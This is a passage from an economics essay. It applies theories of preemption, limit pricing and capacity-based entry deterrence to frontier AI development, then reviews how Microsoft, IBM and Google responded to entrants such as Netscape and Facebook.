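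Firms may also wait to learn from each other. In one of Hoppe's own models, both firms learn whether the technology is any good once one of them adopts it. They race to be first if success is likely, but if it is unlikely enough, each prefers the other to take the risk, and both can end up better off than in the race. This is a plausible account of chatbots before ChatGPT. Google learned from OpenAI's launch that people wanted them, without taking the risk itself, and after that there was much less to learn by waiting.

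### What kind of race frontier AI is

Preemption requires steps that rivals can see and that a firm cannot easily reverse. Data centers fit this well because companies announce them and report their capital spending every quarter, and a company that changes its mind could lose much of the money. Research is harder to observe before a developer releases a model, so the races with hidden progress are a better guide to it. They suggest that a developer has good reason to continue when it seems slightly behind.

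Leads among publicly released models were short in 2025. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, which scored similarly on several mathematics and programming tests. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Developers can't build a new frontier model in three weeks, so the three must have been working in parallel and were probably close to level. The race models predict the most effort when rivals are this close. Still, release dates are weak evidence about who is ahead, because a developer may have a better model it has not released.

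Short leads should make preemption less worthwhile. A firm that expects its rivals to match it within months has little reason to pay double to be first, unless it keeps an advantage after they catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones, and argues that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) may differ from earlier technologies in ways that would let an early leader become dominant. A firm that believes this has a strong reason to preempt, whether or not it is true.

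Moving first could bring a lasting advantage by winning customers, but the evidence so far is mixed. Google's search revenue has kept growing despite chatbots, so OpenAI's head start doesn't seem to have taken most of Google's users before Google could respond. This suggests that a company could survive moving second, at least if it already had the customers. Search revenue doesn't show how loyal people are to a particular chatbot, since many use one alongside a search engine. Business customers can often move a program from one developer's model to another's with modest changes, which should make an early lead with them less valuable.

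Evidence from other industries also gives little support to the idea that the first firm usually wins. Hoppe describes research on 50 markets in which Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had often left out pioneers that failed, which made pioneers look more successful than they were.

Direct tests of preemption have had mixed results. David Genesove found that American newspapers whose only local rival had closed were less likely to adopt a new kind of printing press, as one would expect if rivalry had been pushing newspapers to adopt sooner. But Macher, Miller and Osborne found that cement plants facing more competition were less likely to adopt a better kiln technology, and they saw no strong evidence of preemption.

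High research costs may favor followers in AI. Hoppe's survey includes a model in which a firm can enter now or keep improving its product. Firms race to enter first if improvement mainly takes time, but waiting becomes more attractive if it mainly takes money, and at a high enough cost the second firm does better. Frontier AI is very expensive to develop, and a follower can learn from what the leader publishes. Companies are still rushing to build, which suggests they expect either a lasting advantage from being early or enough revenue to justify building without one.

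If preemption is part of the explanation, the speed of the race may depend less on the incumbents' large stakes than on the entrants' willingness to lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to go first whenever investors would pay for it. The parallel with the models is loose, because they treat adoption as a single event, whereas companies add computing capacity every month. But it does imply a testable prediction. If investors stopped funding the entrants, Alphabet should slow down because nobody else would be about to move, even though its search profit would be unchanged.

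## Keeping newcomers out with capacity, low prices and control of access

Preemption means making an investment before a rival that also wants to make it, whereas entry deterrence means acting beforehand to make it unprofitable for the rival to enter the market at all. An incumbent can deter entry by charging low prices, building a lot of capacity, or withholding something a newcomer would need. All of these cost the incumbent money now, and they work only if the newcomer expects them to still matter after it enters.

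### Low prices

In the 1950s the economist Joe Bain argued that established firms often charge less than the most profitable price to keep entrants out, which economists call limit pricing. Suppose that customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, that each unit costs 40 to make, and that entering the market costs 144. A monopolist facing no threat of entry charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900. Suppose instead that it charges 64 and sells 36, and that a potential entrant expects it to keep making 36 even after entry. The entrant would earn the most by making 12 units, which would push the price down to 52 and earn it 144, just enough to pay for entry. It therefore has no reason to enter, and the incumbent earns 864.

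But the incumbent would not want to keep making 36 units once the entrant had arrived. If each firm chose its most profitable output given the other's, both would make 20 units and earn 400. An entrant that foresees this will enter whatever the price was beforehand, so the incumbent might as well have charged 70 until then. Because a firm can change its price in a day, a low price before entry does not commit it to a low price afterwards.

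Paul Milgrom and John Roberts answered this objection in 1982. In their model, the entrant does not know the incumbent's costs and tries to infer them from its price. Suppose the incumbent's cost is either 40 or 10 a unit. An entrant would earn 400 against the high-cost firm but only 100 against the low-cost one, which would not cover the 144 cost of entry. A low-cost monopolist would charge 55 if the entrant already knew its costs. But a high-cost firm could gain by copying that price. It would earn 675 this year instead of 900, but if the entrant stayed away, it would earn 900 next year instead of 400. A price of 55 therefore does not show that the incumbent's costs are low. To show that, the low-cost firm must charge about 47.60, where copying no longer pays. The lower price costs it about 55 this year and saves it the 425 it would lose to an entrant next year.

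Here the low price keeps out only an entrant that would have stayed out anyway had it known the incumbent's costs. A high-cost incumbent gains nothing from pretending to have low costs, so it charges 70 and the entrant comes in. But if the entrant is already more than about 85 percent sure that costs are low, limit pricing excludes a firm that could have entered profitably. Both kinds of incumbent can then charge 55, so the entrant learns nothing from the price and stays out even when costs are high.

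### Capacity that the firm can't take back

Avinash Dixit's 1980 article *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* gives a more direct answer: the incumbent can change its own later incentives. Dixit splits the cost of a unit into the cost of capacity, which the firm pays in advance and can't recover, and the cost of using that capacity. Suppose capacity accounts for 30 of the 40 in the example, and labor and materials for the other 10. Before the incumbent builds, each unit costs it 40. Afterwards, the 30 is spent whether or not it produces anything, so producing a unit costs it only another 10, while the entrant still has to pay 40.

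If the incumbent builds capacity for 36 units before the entrant decides, it will want to use all of it even if the entrant comes in. The entrant could again earn no more than 144, so it stays out. The price is 64, as in Bain's version, but now the incumbent would carry out its threat. Deterrence lowers the incumbent's profit by 36. If it let the entrant in, it could earn at most 450, by building capacity for 30 units.

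This only works if entry costs between 100 and 225. Above 225, the 30 units of capacity that a monopolist would build without any threat of entry are already enough to keep the entrant out. Below 100, no amount of capacity deters entry, because the incumbent would use at most 40 units after entry, and the entrant can earn 100 when it does.

Michael Spence suggested in 1977 that an incumbent could keep spare capacity idle and threaten to use it if anyone entered. Dixit objected that a firm usually wants to produce less when it shares a market than when it has no rivals, so capacity left idle before entry would stay idle afterwards. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer later found demand conditions under which idle capacity can work, but in Dixit's basic case an incumbent that deters entry runs its plants at full capacity. Full use of capacity is therefore not evidence against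 an attempt to keep others out.

### Acting tough or acting soft

Investing more is not always the best way for a firm to protect its market. In 1984, Fudenberg and Tirole sorted investment choices by whether the investment makes the firm a tougher or softer competitor, and whether the firm wants to keep the rival out or share the market with it. If the firm expects to share the market, the best choice also depends on how the two compete. A rival usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, but to a large expansion by producing less.

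| What the incumbent wants | If investing makes it tougher | If investing makes it softer |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the rival out | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") |
| To live with a rival that competes on output or capacity | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") |
| To live with a rival that competes on price | Invest less ("puppy dog") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

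A plant with low running costs makes its owner a tougher competitor. A large base of loyal customers can make a firm a softer one, because it would earn less from all of them if it cut its price to win a few more. A firm that hopes to deter entry might therefore want fewer loyal customers, while one that has accepted a price-cutting rival might want more.

The top two rows of the table are the same, which makes deterrence hard to detect. A firm that competes on capacity should build a lot of it, whether it hopes to exclude the newcomer or only to limit how much the newcomer produces. In the numerical example, an incumbent that has given up on exclusion still builds capacity for 30 units, compared with the 20 it would have produced if both firms had moved at the same time.

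### What firms did when someone threatened to enter

Economists have found less deterrence in real markets than these models might suggest. The clearest reactions come from airlines, where outsiders can see that a rival may enter a route before it does. When Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, serves the airport at one end of a route and then adds the airport at the other end, the chance that it starts flying between them rises to 18.5 percent a quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005) followed the fares of seven major carriers on 704 such routes between 1993 and 2004.

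By the time Southwest was operating at both ends of a route but not yet flying it, the major carriers' fares there were 17 percent lower than two to three years before. The drop grew to 29 percent after Southwest entered, so more than half of its effect on fares came before it flew the route. Falling costs at the airports explain little of the early drop, which was still 15 percent after Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for changes in fares on the same carriers' other routes.

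It is less clear whether the carriers hoped to keep Southwest out. On 223 other routes, Southwest had announced in advance that it would begin flying as soon as it arrived at the second airport, so carriers could no longer deter it. Fares on those routes didn't fall significantly before entry, which is what one would expect if the cuts elsewhere were meant to deter. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that carriers behaved the same way on both sets of routes. Goolsbee and Syverson also suggest that low fares may have kept business travelers loyal, which would help a carrier even if Southwest came, as it had on 533 of the 704 routes by the end of 2004.

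The carriers did not clearly add seats or flights. Their planes were fuller, whereas building spare capacity would have left them emptier. By contrast, *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025), a later airline study covering 1999 to 2022, reports that fares fell by only 6 to 8 percent before entry, while capacity rose by 10 to 40 percent. But the increase may not all be a response to the threat, because some of it came as much as six quarters before the threat was established, and growing demand on a route would attract both more flights and Southwest.

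Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, found that incumbents in 38 chemical industries rarely built excess capacity to deter entry and generally invested in much the same way as entrants did. Dixit's model ought to fit better in chemicals, because plants are expensive and last for decades. In a companion article on 39 products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman found that incumbents in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer had arrived, so this investment mostly defended their market share rather than preventing entry.

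Dow Chemical's magnesium business is an exception. In the 1960s, when several companies announced plans to enter, Dow promised aluminum makers six years of gradual price cuts and charged other buyers slightly less than the cost of producing magnesium in the small plants that were easiest to set up. It also kept announcing new and reactivated capacity. Lieberman (2000) judges in *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* that these tactics appear to have held off large-scale entry, although two start-ups also had serious, unrelated technical problems. By the early 1970s Dow was again the only American producer. It then raised its prices, doubling them in 1974, and the aluminum company Alcoa opened a magnesium plant two years later.

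Dow got much of its idle capacity cheaply because the government had built it during the Second World War. Lieberman notes that Dow never built idle capacity when it had to pay the full cost itself. This is consistent with deterring newcomers being useful but seldom worth the cost of a new factory.

Evidence from drug makers helps show when firms try to deter entry. A company with a patented drug knows the date from which makers of cheap generic copies may enter its market. Ellison and Ellison (2011) studied 63 drugs whose American patents expired between 1986 and 1992, and sorted them into five groups by revenue. None of the drugs in the lowest-revenue group faced a generic within three years, compared with 43 percent in the second group and 80 to 92 percent in the top three. As in the middle range of Dixit's example, deterrence should be worth attempting only in the second group, because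 generic makers would have stayed out of the smallest markets anyway and could not have been kept out of the large ones.

Companies selling these drugs can deter entry by advertising less, a strategy called the "lean and hungry look". Advertising a drug to doctors also helps sell the generic, because pharmacists often substitute it, so letting the market shrink makes entry less attractive. Relative to sales, companies in the second group sent representatives to doctors' offices about a quarter as much as those in the groups just above and below it. This dip was significant at the 5 percent level in one statistical test but not in another. Ellison and Ellison found no convincing sign of deterrence in prices or in the number of forms in which companies sold each drug, and they describe their evidence as not very strong.

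### Data centers as a commitment

An AI data center looks a lot like Dixit's plant. The owner pays for the building and the chips before serving any customers, and then has good reason to keep them in use even at low prices. A newcomer that has yet to build must include the full cost of the building and chips when deciding whether to enter.

But large spending on chips is a weaker commitment than it appears, because the owner can put the same chips to other uses. Suppose the incumbent in the example could rent out unused capacity and recover 15 of the 30 it had spent on each unit. Using a unit of capacity in the contested market would then cost it 25 instead of 10, counting the lost rent. After entry it would produce only 30 units and rent out the rest, and the entrant would earn 225, more than enough to cover the cost of entry. Alphabet can move computing capacity between search, its own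 AI research and its cloud customers. A new data center therefore commits the company to AI in general much more than to defending any one product, and it deters makers of rival chatbots less than one might expect from its size.

Capacity also deters entry less as it ages. Kshirsagar and Chen argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, though companies spread their cost over five or six years in their accounts. They argue that chips wear out physically, relying partly on an unnamed Google engineer, and that newer chips are much better. By their figures, producing text on a three-year-old Nvidia H100 costs about five times as much as on its successor. When the incumbent has to spend half of the 30 for each unit of capacity again, it is in the same position as the incumbent that could rent half of it out, and the entrant can again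 earn 225.

An incumbent can avoid this problem by replacing equipment early. Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey showed in 1980 that a firm relying on capital to deter entry should replace it before it wears out, so that rivals never get a chance to enter while the firm is still free not to reinvest. Large technology companies buy chips every quarter, so their equipment never all needs replacing at once. But they would do this in a growing market even if they weren't trying to deter entry, and the buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips.

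The one-to-three-year estimate is probably too short as a measure of commitment. An old chip remains a threat to newcomers as long as it earns more than it costs to run. When computing capacity is scarce, that can be well after a better chip has appeared.

Kshirsagar and Chen are more concerned with how the accounting affects competition. A $30,000 chip depreciated over six years adds $5,000 a year to reported costs, but if it lasts only three years, the true figure is $10,000. They call the difference a "capital subsidy" and argue that it lets Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their partners charge low prices, while reporting healthy profits, until business customers have built their operations around one supplier. Nobody pays the companies this subsidy. They spend the full $30,000 when they buy the chip, so the accounting helps them only if it leads investors to supply money on better terms.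 Investors can read the depreciation period in the annual report, so it's hard to believe that they all miss it.

Short-lived chips also have a consequence that runs the other way. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, newcomers could buy cables cheaply and use them for years. Kshirsagar and Chen point out that surplus AI chips would be nearly obsolete by the time a newcomer got hold of them. Chips that age quickly are a poor threat, but they also leave little behind for the next entrant. (Their argument that customer lock-in will matter more than computing capacity rests partly on the premise that AI capabilities were leveling off. Models have improved rapidly since, which makes capacity more valuable than they assumed.)

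As with drugs, deterrence is worth paying for only where entry is in doubt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have already entered, and a start-up with a few million dollars can't train a frontier model whatever Alphabet builds. The entrants who might still be deterred are a fairly small number of well-funded developers, plus governments and large firms in other industries. Incumbents seem unlikely to build on the present scale mainly to discourage them. A more plausible strategic reason is to take a larger share of a market that rivals have already entered, which is the "top dog" strategy of a firm that no longer tries to exclude anyone.

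### Free and bundled AI features

Google charges nothing for AI answers in search, and several companies offer free chatbots even though each question costs them money to answer. This resembles limit pricing, but so does much ordinary competition. Web search was free long before ChatGPT because advertisers paid for it. OpenAI has offered a free version of ChatGPT since launching it, when the company had no established business to protect. An incumbent that gives its product away may simply be matching an entrant that did so to attract users.

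Bundling is more likely to keep newcomers out. In January 2025, Google began including its Gemini assistant in its Workspace subscriptions for businesses. A common plan had cost $12 per user a month, or $32 with Gemini, and the new price was $14 with Gemini included. A business that already uses Workspace gets an assistant for $2 more per user a month and has less reason to buy another one separately. A start-up selling a similar assistant would have to make it much better or very cheap. Microsoft's free browser in the 1990s raised the same question of whether bundling shuts out competitors.

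Google could still have chosen the low price because it was the most profitable, rather than to keep rivals out. Once a company has built the assistant, adding a user who asks few questions costs little, and a bundle can earn more than separate sales when customers differ in what they value. The $2 price rise also applied to customers who didn't want Gemini, which doesn't fit well with a strategy of cutting prices. The limit-pricing explanation holds only if Google accepted a lower profit to influence firms that had not yet entered.

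The signaling that Milgrom and Roberts describe probably plays only a small part. A low price for an AI feature might suggest that Google can run models cheaply, and its costs are hard to see from outside. But newcomers can also learn about costs from the price of rented computing capacity and from running openly available models. Ellison and Ellison make a similar point about generic drug makers, who had too much information for the simplest signaling model to be convincing. Low prices today are more likely to affect later entry through habit and switching costs. A business that has trained its staff on one assistant will not change for a small saving, so a free year can keep out a rival in a way that a price cut alone could not.

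The airline study suggests a way to tell whether incumbents are deterring entry or competing for users. Goolsbee and Syverson compared routes that Southwest might enter with routes it was certain to enter. A researcher could similarly compare kinds of software where a new AI assistant might still appear with those where strong rivals are already established. Incumbents are probably trying to deter entry if they give away more in the first group, and are more likely competing for users if they give away as much in both.

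### Open and closed weights

A developer can also control access to the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run and modify the model without the developer's help. A developer that withholds them usually sells access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. People have described both releasing and withholding weights as ways to keep rivals down, but the two claims can't both be true in the same circumstances.

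Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse when an incumbent profits from limiting what it publishes. The incumbent sells access to an AI model to a business that builds a product on it, and a newcomer offers a competing model one period later. The incumbent sets its fee and its openness, meaning how much it publishes to make adaptation easier, from documentation and tools up to the weights. Openness increases use of the incumbent's model at first, but makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt later, because the business can reuse the published material. The business also gains experience with the incumbent's model, which in the basic version of the analysis is of no use with any other model. If both developers later charge the same fee, the business stays with the incumbent when this experience is worth at least as much as the published material.

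In the basic version, the newcomer always enters. In an extension, it must pay a fixed cost to enter, after seeing the incumbent's second-period price. The incumbent can then deter entry in either of two ways.

The incumbent can publish so little that entry would be unprofitable even if the newcomer won the customer. In a numerical example from Xu and colleagues, openness runs from 0 (nothing published) to 1.5 (everything published), and winning the customer would bring the newcomer 2.81 at the lowest level and 7.03 at the highest. If entry costs 4.5, their formulas imply that the incumbent should limit openness to 0.6, where the newcomer would only recover its entry cost and so stays out. The incumbent gives up some early revenue but can charge the full monopoly fee later. Leaving aside any benefit from the customer's experience, it earns about 12.8 over the two periods, compared with 7.8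 if it had published everything and lost the customer.

If entry costs less than 2.81, the incumbent can't make it unprofitable by withholding. It can instead commit to a second-period fee too low for the newcomer to win the customer, though it must still limit its openness enough for the customer's experience to outweigh what the newcomer could reuse. This is limit pricing, and as critics of Bain's version pointed out, the incumbent would rather raise the fee once the newcomer has stayed away. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that it can't, for example because it has signed a contract or published a fixed tariff for the period. Their result for this second method depends on that commitment.

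In this theory, releasing weights never deters newcomers, partly because the newcomer's fee is assumed to be fixed, so free weights can't push it down. In practice, free weights might lower the fee. A developer that gives away a good AI model leaves less revenue for anyone trying to sell one of similar quality, and this most hurts firms that have nothing else to sell. The developer giving the model away needs another source of income. Alibaba, for example, releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges for running them in its cloud.

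Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025. It earned its money from advertising, so it had little to lose by giving models away, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly in 2024. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on another company's closed model, as its apps had depended on Apple's phones. That motive was defensive, but the aim was to stop other companies from controlling access to AI rather than to stop them from entering the market.

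The license fits this reading. It let almost anyone, including start-ups, use Llama commercially for free, but the handful of other companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. A firm that wanted to keep newcomers out would have restricted small companies instead. Llama's free release may well have discouraged some firms from training mid-quality models of their own to sell, but new firms kept entering at the frontier, including xAI, which was founded in the same year that Meta began releasing Llama.

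In April 2026, Xu and colleagues note, Meta introduced its new model, Muse Spark, through its own apps and an API, without the downloadable weights it had offered for Llama. Their theory could explain this change, because it holds that a developer has more reason to withhold what rivals could reuse when it expects to earn money from keeping its customers. Meta has that reason now that it sells access through an API, but it mostly lacked it when it gave Llama away. A company might also close its weights because it worries about misuse or because a model has become too expensive to give away, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which of these motives Meta had.

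OpenAI moved partly in the opposite direction. In August 2025 it released the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed. Like Meta, it gave away models that brought in little revenue and held back the ones it hoped to sell. Both firms' choices make sense as ordinary business decisions about what to charge for. The case that either firm used its weights to deter entry is weak, especially for the weights it released, because newcomers can use those too.

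## How earlier technology giants met threats of entry

Prices and investment figures rarely show why a company acted, but lawsuits sometimes do, because courts can make executives hand over their emails. Much of the public record of how Microsoft and Facebook responded to threatening newcomers comes from trials. The evidence on Google depends more on later testimony, company statements and press reports.

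### Microsoft against Netscape

In the mid-1990s, most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, and most programs ran only on Windows. Developers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and users bought it because it had the most programs. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, released in December 1994, threatened to break this cycle. It ran on more than fifteen operating systems, and developers could write programs that ran on top of it. If enough developers did so, customers could leave Windows without losing their programs.

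In his 1999 *Findings of Fact* in the government's antitrust case, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described Microsoft's response to Netscape. In May 1995 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, warned his executives that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system", making Windows easy to replace. The danger was remote even three years later, when Windows 98 offered developers nearly ten thousand functions to build on, while Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java, which came with it, together offered fewer than a thousand.

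Microsoft first proposed that Netscape stop developing its own platform for Windows 95. When Netscape declined, Microsoft withheld technical information for more than three months, and Netscape missed most of the holiday selling season. Microsoft expanded the team for its browser, Internet Explorer, from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999. It spent over $100 million a year on development and $30 million on marketing. It gave the browser away, cut the price of Windows for computer makers that promoted it, and paid the internet provider AOL a bounty for each subscriber converted to Internet Explorer.

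Jackson asked how much of this Microsoft would have done without the threat, which is the test for defensive investment. He thought Microsoft might still have included a free browser with Windows and spent nearly as much on developing it, because customers wanted web access and IBM planned to put a browser in its own operating system. But Microsoft would not have paid other firms to drop Navigator, and persuading Apple to install Internet Explorer on Macs could not have sold more copies of Windows. So the development budget, the most visible spending, was probably mostly ordinary investment, while the bounties, discounts and forgone license fees were defensive.

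Between early 1996 and late summer 1998, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 70 percent to about 50 percent, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5 percent to about 50 percent. AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998. Jackson attributed the shift in share mainly to Microsoft's control of distribution, because Internet Explorer was gaining quickly months before it won many head-to-head reviews. Users got free browsers that improved quickly, but computer makers could not offer Windows without Internet Explorer, and Windows 98 sometimes opened it even for people who preferred Navigator.

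Jackson did not find enough evidence that Navigator and Java would otherwise have brought real competition to Windows by then. David Evans, an economist who had advised Microsoft, criticized Jackson's findings more broadly in *All the Facts That Fit*, arguing that they lacked a comprehensive economic and legal analysis. In 2001 an appeals court upheld much of the ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but overturned an order to break up the company.

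Competition over browsers delayed some of Microsoft's other work. In early 1997 its executives decided to hold back Windows 98 until the next version of Internet Explorer was ready to be included, even if computer makers missed the holiday season. Customers therefore waited longer for support for new hardware, a feature unrelated to browsing.

### Did the browser contest make Windows less secure?

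Jackson found that Microsoft had mixed browser code into the same files as Windows code, mainly so that nobody could delete the browser without crippling the system. He concluded that this made a browser crash more likely to bring down the whole computer and made it easier for viruses to spread from the browser to the rest of the system. Microsoft disputed the finding on appeal, saying that the same code performed both browser and Windows functions, but the appeals court let the finding stand because other testimony supported it.

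This is the best evidence that defending Windows harmed security. But the harm came from a deliberate design choice rather than hurried work, and Jackson was describing a risk, not an actual attack.

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that security now came before new features. In his memo, reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he admitted that Microsoft had won customers by adding features, but he did not mention Netscape or the browser contest. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the memo to a series of attacks that included "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda.

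The "I Love You" worm spread in 2000 when people opened a script attached to an email, so it didn't need a browser flaw. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reports that the Code Red worm infected more than 300,000 computers in 2001 through Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had been giving that software away with Windows while Netscape sold its own, so the software was part of the same push into the internet. But this doesn't show that competition with Netscape caused the flaw Code Red exploited.

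The Nimda worm of September 2001 has the closest connection to the browser. It spread in several ways, including through a flaw in Internet Explorer that let an email attachment run without the reader opening it. Microsoft's email programs used the browser to display messages, so the flaw affected them too. Even in this case, Microsoft may have shared the browser component for ordinary engineering reasons, and it had issued a fix about six months before the attack.

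Years of rewarding features over security plausibly left Windows easier to attack, but nobody has established that less intense competition with Netscape would have prevented these failures. A more general explanation is that security is hard to observe. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) contrasts security with performance goals and feature lists, where managers can track progress more easily. A company in a hurry will tend to neglect work that is hard to observe, whoever its rival is.

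Microsoft's victory over Netscape may also have done as much damage as the race itself. All three attacks came after Netscape had lost its independence. With Netscape gone, Microsoft had much less reason to improve its browser. It released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and took more than five years to release version 7, while attackers kept finding security holes in version 6.

### Why willing incumbents still fail

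Microsoft had protected Windows, but it had not built much of a business on the browser. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, compare this with IBM's experience in personal computers. They ask why dominant firms so often do badly in a new technology when they could share resources between the old business and the new one. If sharing doesn't help, a dominant firm could imitate an entrant by setting up what Bresnahan and colleagues call a "firm within a firm".

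IBM gave the job of building a personal computer to a separate group in Florida, which bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, and sold the machine through ordinary shops. The IBM PC launched in 1981 and was a great success. Trouble began as the new business grew and needed resources that IBM's older business was also using.

The most important of these was IBM's reputation. Companies bought its large mainframe computers because they trusted IBM to deliver reliable machines that worked together. The personal computer business needed to move quickly and match cheap rivals, which sometimes meant selling a product that was merely good enough. A faulty PC could lose IBM a mainframe sale, so the mainframe managers had good reason to want a say over PCs. But their caution made the PC business slower than its competitors. Because both businesses shared IBM's reputation,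 one had to compromise to suit the other.

At Microsoft the shared asset was Windows. A browser is most likely to become a standard if it works equally well on every system, but Windows gained most from a browser that worked best on Windows. In December 1996 James Allchin, a senior executive, argued that treating Internet Explorer as a product for all systems meant "losing our biggest advantage", and his side won. Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that the conflict at both companies ended with the old business controlling the new one, which "effectively crippled" the new business.

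This explanation does not require foolish or complacent managers. It also differs from the replacement effect, because the two businesses can interfere with each other even when they do not compete for the same customers. An independent unit avoids the conflict only until it needs the incumbent's brand, sales force or existing users, which are the incumbent's main advantages over a start-up. Google faces a version of this problem on its search page, where advertisements and AI answers now share space.

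Two cases cannot show how common the problem is, and IBM's has a competing explanation. Intel and Microsoft were free to sell the same parts to anyone, so other manufacturers could copy the PC and undercut IBM however well IBM organized itself. (Satya Nadella, now Microsoft's chief executive, has used IBM's fate as a warning about relying on OpenAI.)

### Google builds its own phones and browser

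Google's profits came from search advertising, but people reached its search engine through other companies' software. Microsoft had a rival search engine and controlled the main browser, and it could have gained similar control on phones. In 2005, Google bought Android, a small company working on phone software, reportedly for at least $50 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time, later testified that the company had been worried about Microsoft succeeding in phones.

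Google executives gave a different reason for Android once Apple's iPhone had taken off. In 2010 Vic Gundotra told developers that without Android, people would have had only one company, one device and one carrier to choose from. Google bought Android more than a year before Apple showed the iPhone, so Schmidt's account fits the original decision better, but Gundotra's may explain why Google later invested so much more in Android.

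Google let manufacturers use Android for free and shared advertising revenue with phone companies. In 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android, told a court that Android had brought in $31 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit. These figures make it hard to treat Android as purely defensive, although they don't measure what Google gained by owning it, because Google could have sold some of the same advertising on other companies' phones.

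Google released its Chrome browser in 2008 for similar reasons. By May 2012 the measurement firm StatCounter ranked it first among browsers worldwide. Chrome was faster than Internet Explorer, which Microsoft had neglected, and Google advertised it on the most visited page on the web. David Farquhar, a computer security professional, writes that Google passed Internet Explorer by giving Chrome away, but Internet Explorer was also free, so price cannot be the whole explanation.

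Android and Chrome largely removed the danger that another company would cut Google off from its users, except on the iPhone. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones, and that such contracts had illegally protected its search monopoly.

Users gained cheap smartphones and a better browser, but Google attached conditions. The European Commission fined it €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for making manufacturers install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted its app store. Azoulay and colleagues use smartphones as the precedent for their prediction that incumbents will control frontier AI. But Google was itself an entrant in phones, and gained its position by displacing incumbents such as Nokia.

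Chrome is the clearest case of a company competing by taking more care. Google designed it to run web pages in a "sandbox", which limits what a malicious page can do to the rest of the computer, and promoted this as an advantage over existing browsers. Google was less careful with Chrome's legal terms, which gave it broad rights over anything people posted through the browser. After users objected, Google withdrew the clause and explained that it had reused text from its other services.

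Android's main weakness came from how Google distributed it to win the market quickly, rather than from how quickly Google wrote the code. Google let manufacturers adapt the software, which helped it spread, but security fixes had to pass through manufacturers and phone carriers, and many phones received them late or never. In 2015 researchers reported flaws in how Android handled video that put an estimated 950 million devices at risk, and Google began issuing monthly security updates.

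### Google+ against Facebook

Facebook threatened Google in a different way, because people were spending more time on a network that Google could not fully search, and Facebook could sell advertising based on what it knew about them and their friends. Google's search revenue was still growing strongly, so the company was protecting future growth at least as much as existing profits.

Google's first major response to Facebook, in February 2010, was Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Buzz automatically connected people with those they emailed most, and its initial settings could make these contacts public. Google admitted that it had tested Buzz only on its own employees, skipping the outside trials it often used, and it changed the settings within days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator, charged Google with deceiving users, and the company settled in 2011 by accepting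 twenty years of privacy audits. Among the products in these contests, Buzz had the most direct link between a shortcut in testing and harm, though the public record doesn't prove that Google took the shortcut because it feared Facebook.

Google tried again with Google+ in June 2011. Larry Page had become chief executive that April, and employees learned from a memo that everyone's bonus could rise or fall by up to 25 percent depending on the company's progress in social products. Google promoted Google+ in its search results and later required a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. The company never published the total cost.

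Google seems to have learned from Buzz when it built Google+, which let people sort their contacts into "circles" and choose which circles saw each post. But most people's friends were already on Facebook, and Google could not get them to switch by showing them a button. In 2018 Google disclosed that 90 percent of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds. Users did benefit from the effort, since Google Photos began as part of Google+ and outlived it.

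The disclosure came with news that a flaw in the interface for outside developers had let apps read profile details that users had not made public, such as email addresses and occupations. Google estimated that the flaw affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 apps could have used the interface. It found no sign of misuse, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks. Google had fixed the flaw in March 2018 but told nobody outside the company until October, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. According to the newspaper, Google staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention.

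The dates don't support the occasional claim that this exposure resulted from Google's rush to catch Facebook. The newspaper traced the flaw to 2015, four years after Google+ launched, when Google was already separating its other products from it. A November 2018 update, released after Google had announced that it would close the service, introduced a second flaw that exposed data from 52.5 million accounts for six days. Both flaws look more like the result of neglecting a failed product than of rushing, though Google has not published enough about either to be sure. Google's secrecy is better documented than any link between the flaws and its race with Facebook.

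### Facebook buys Instagram

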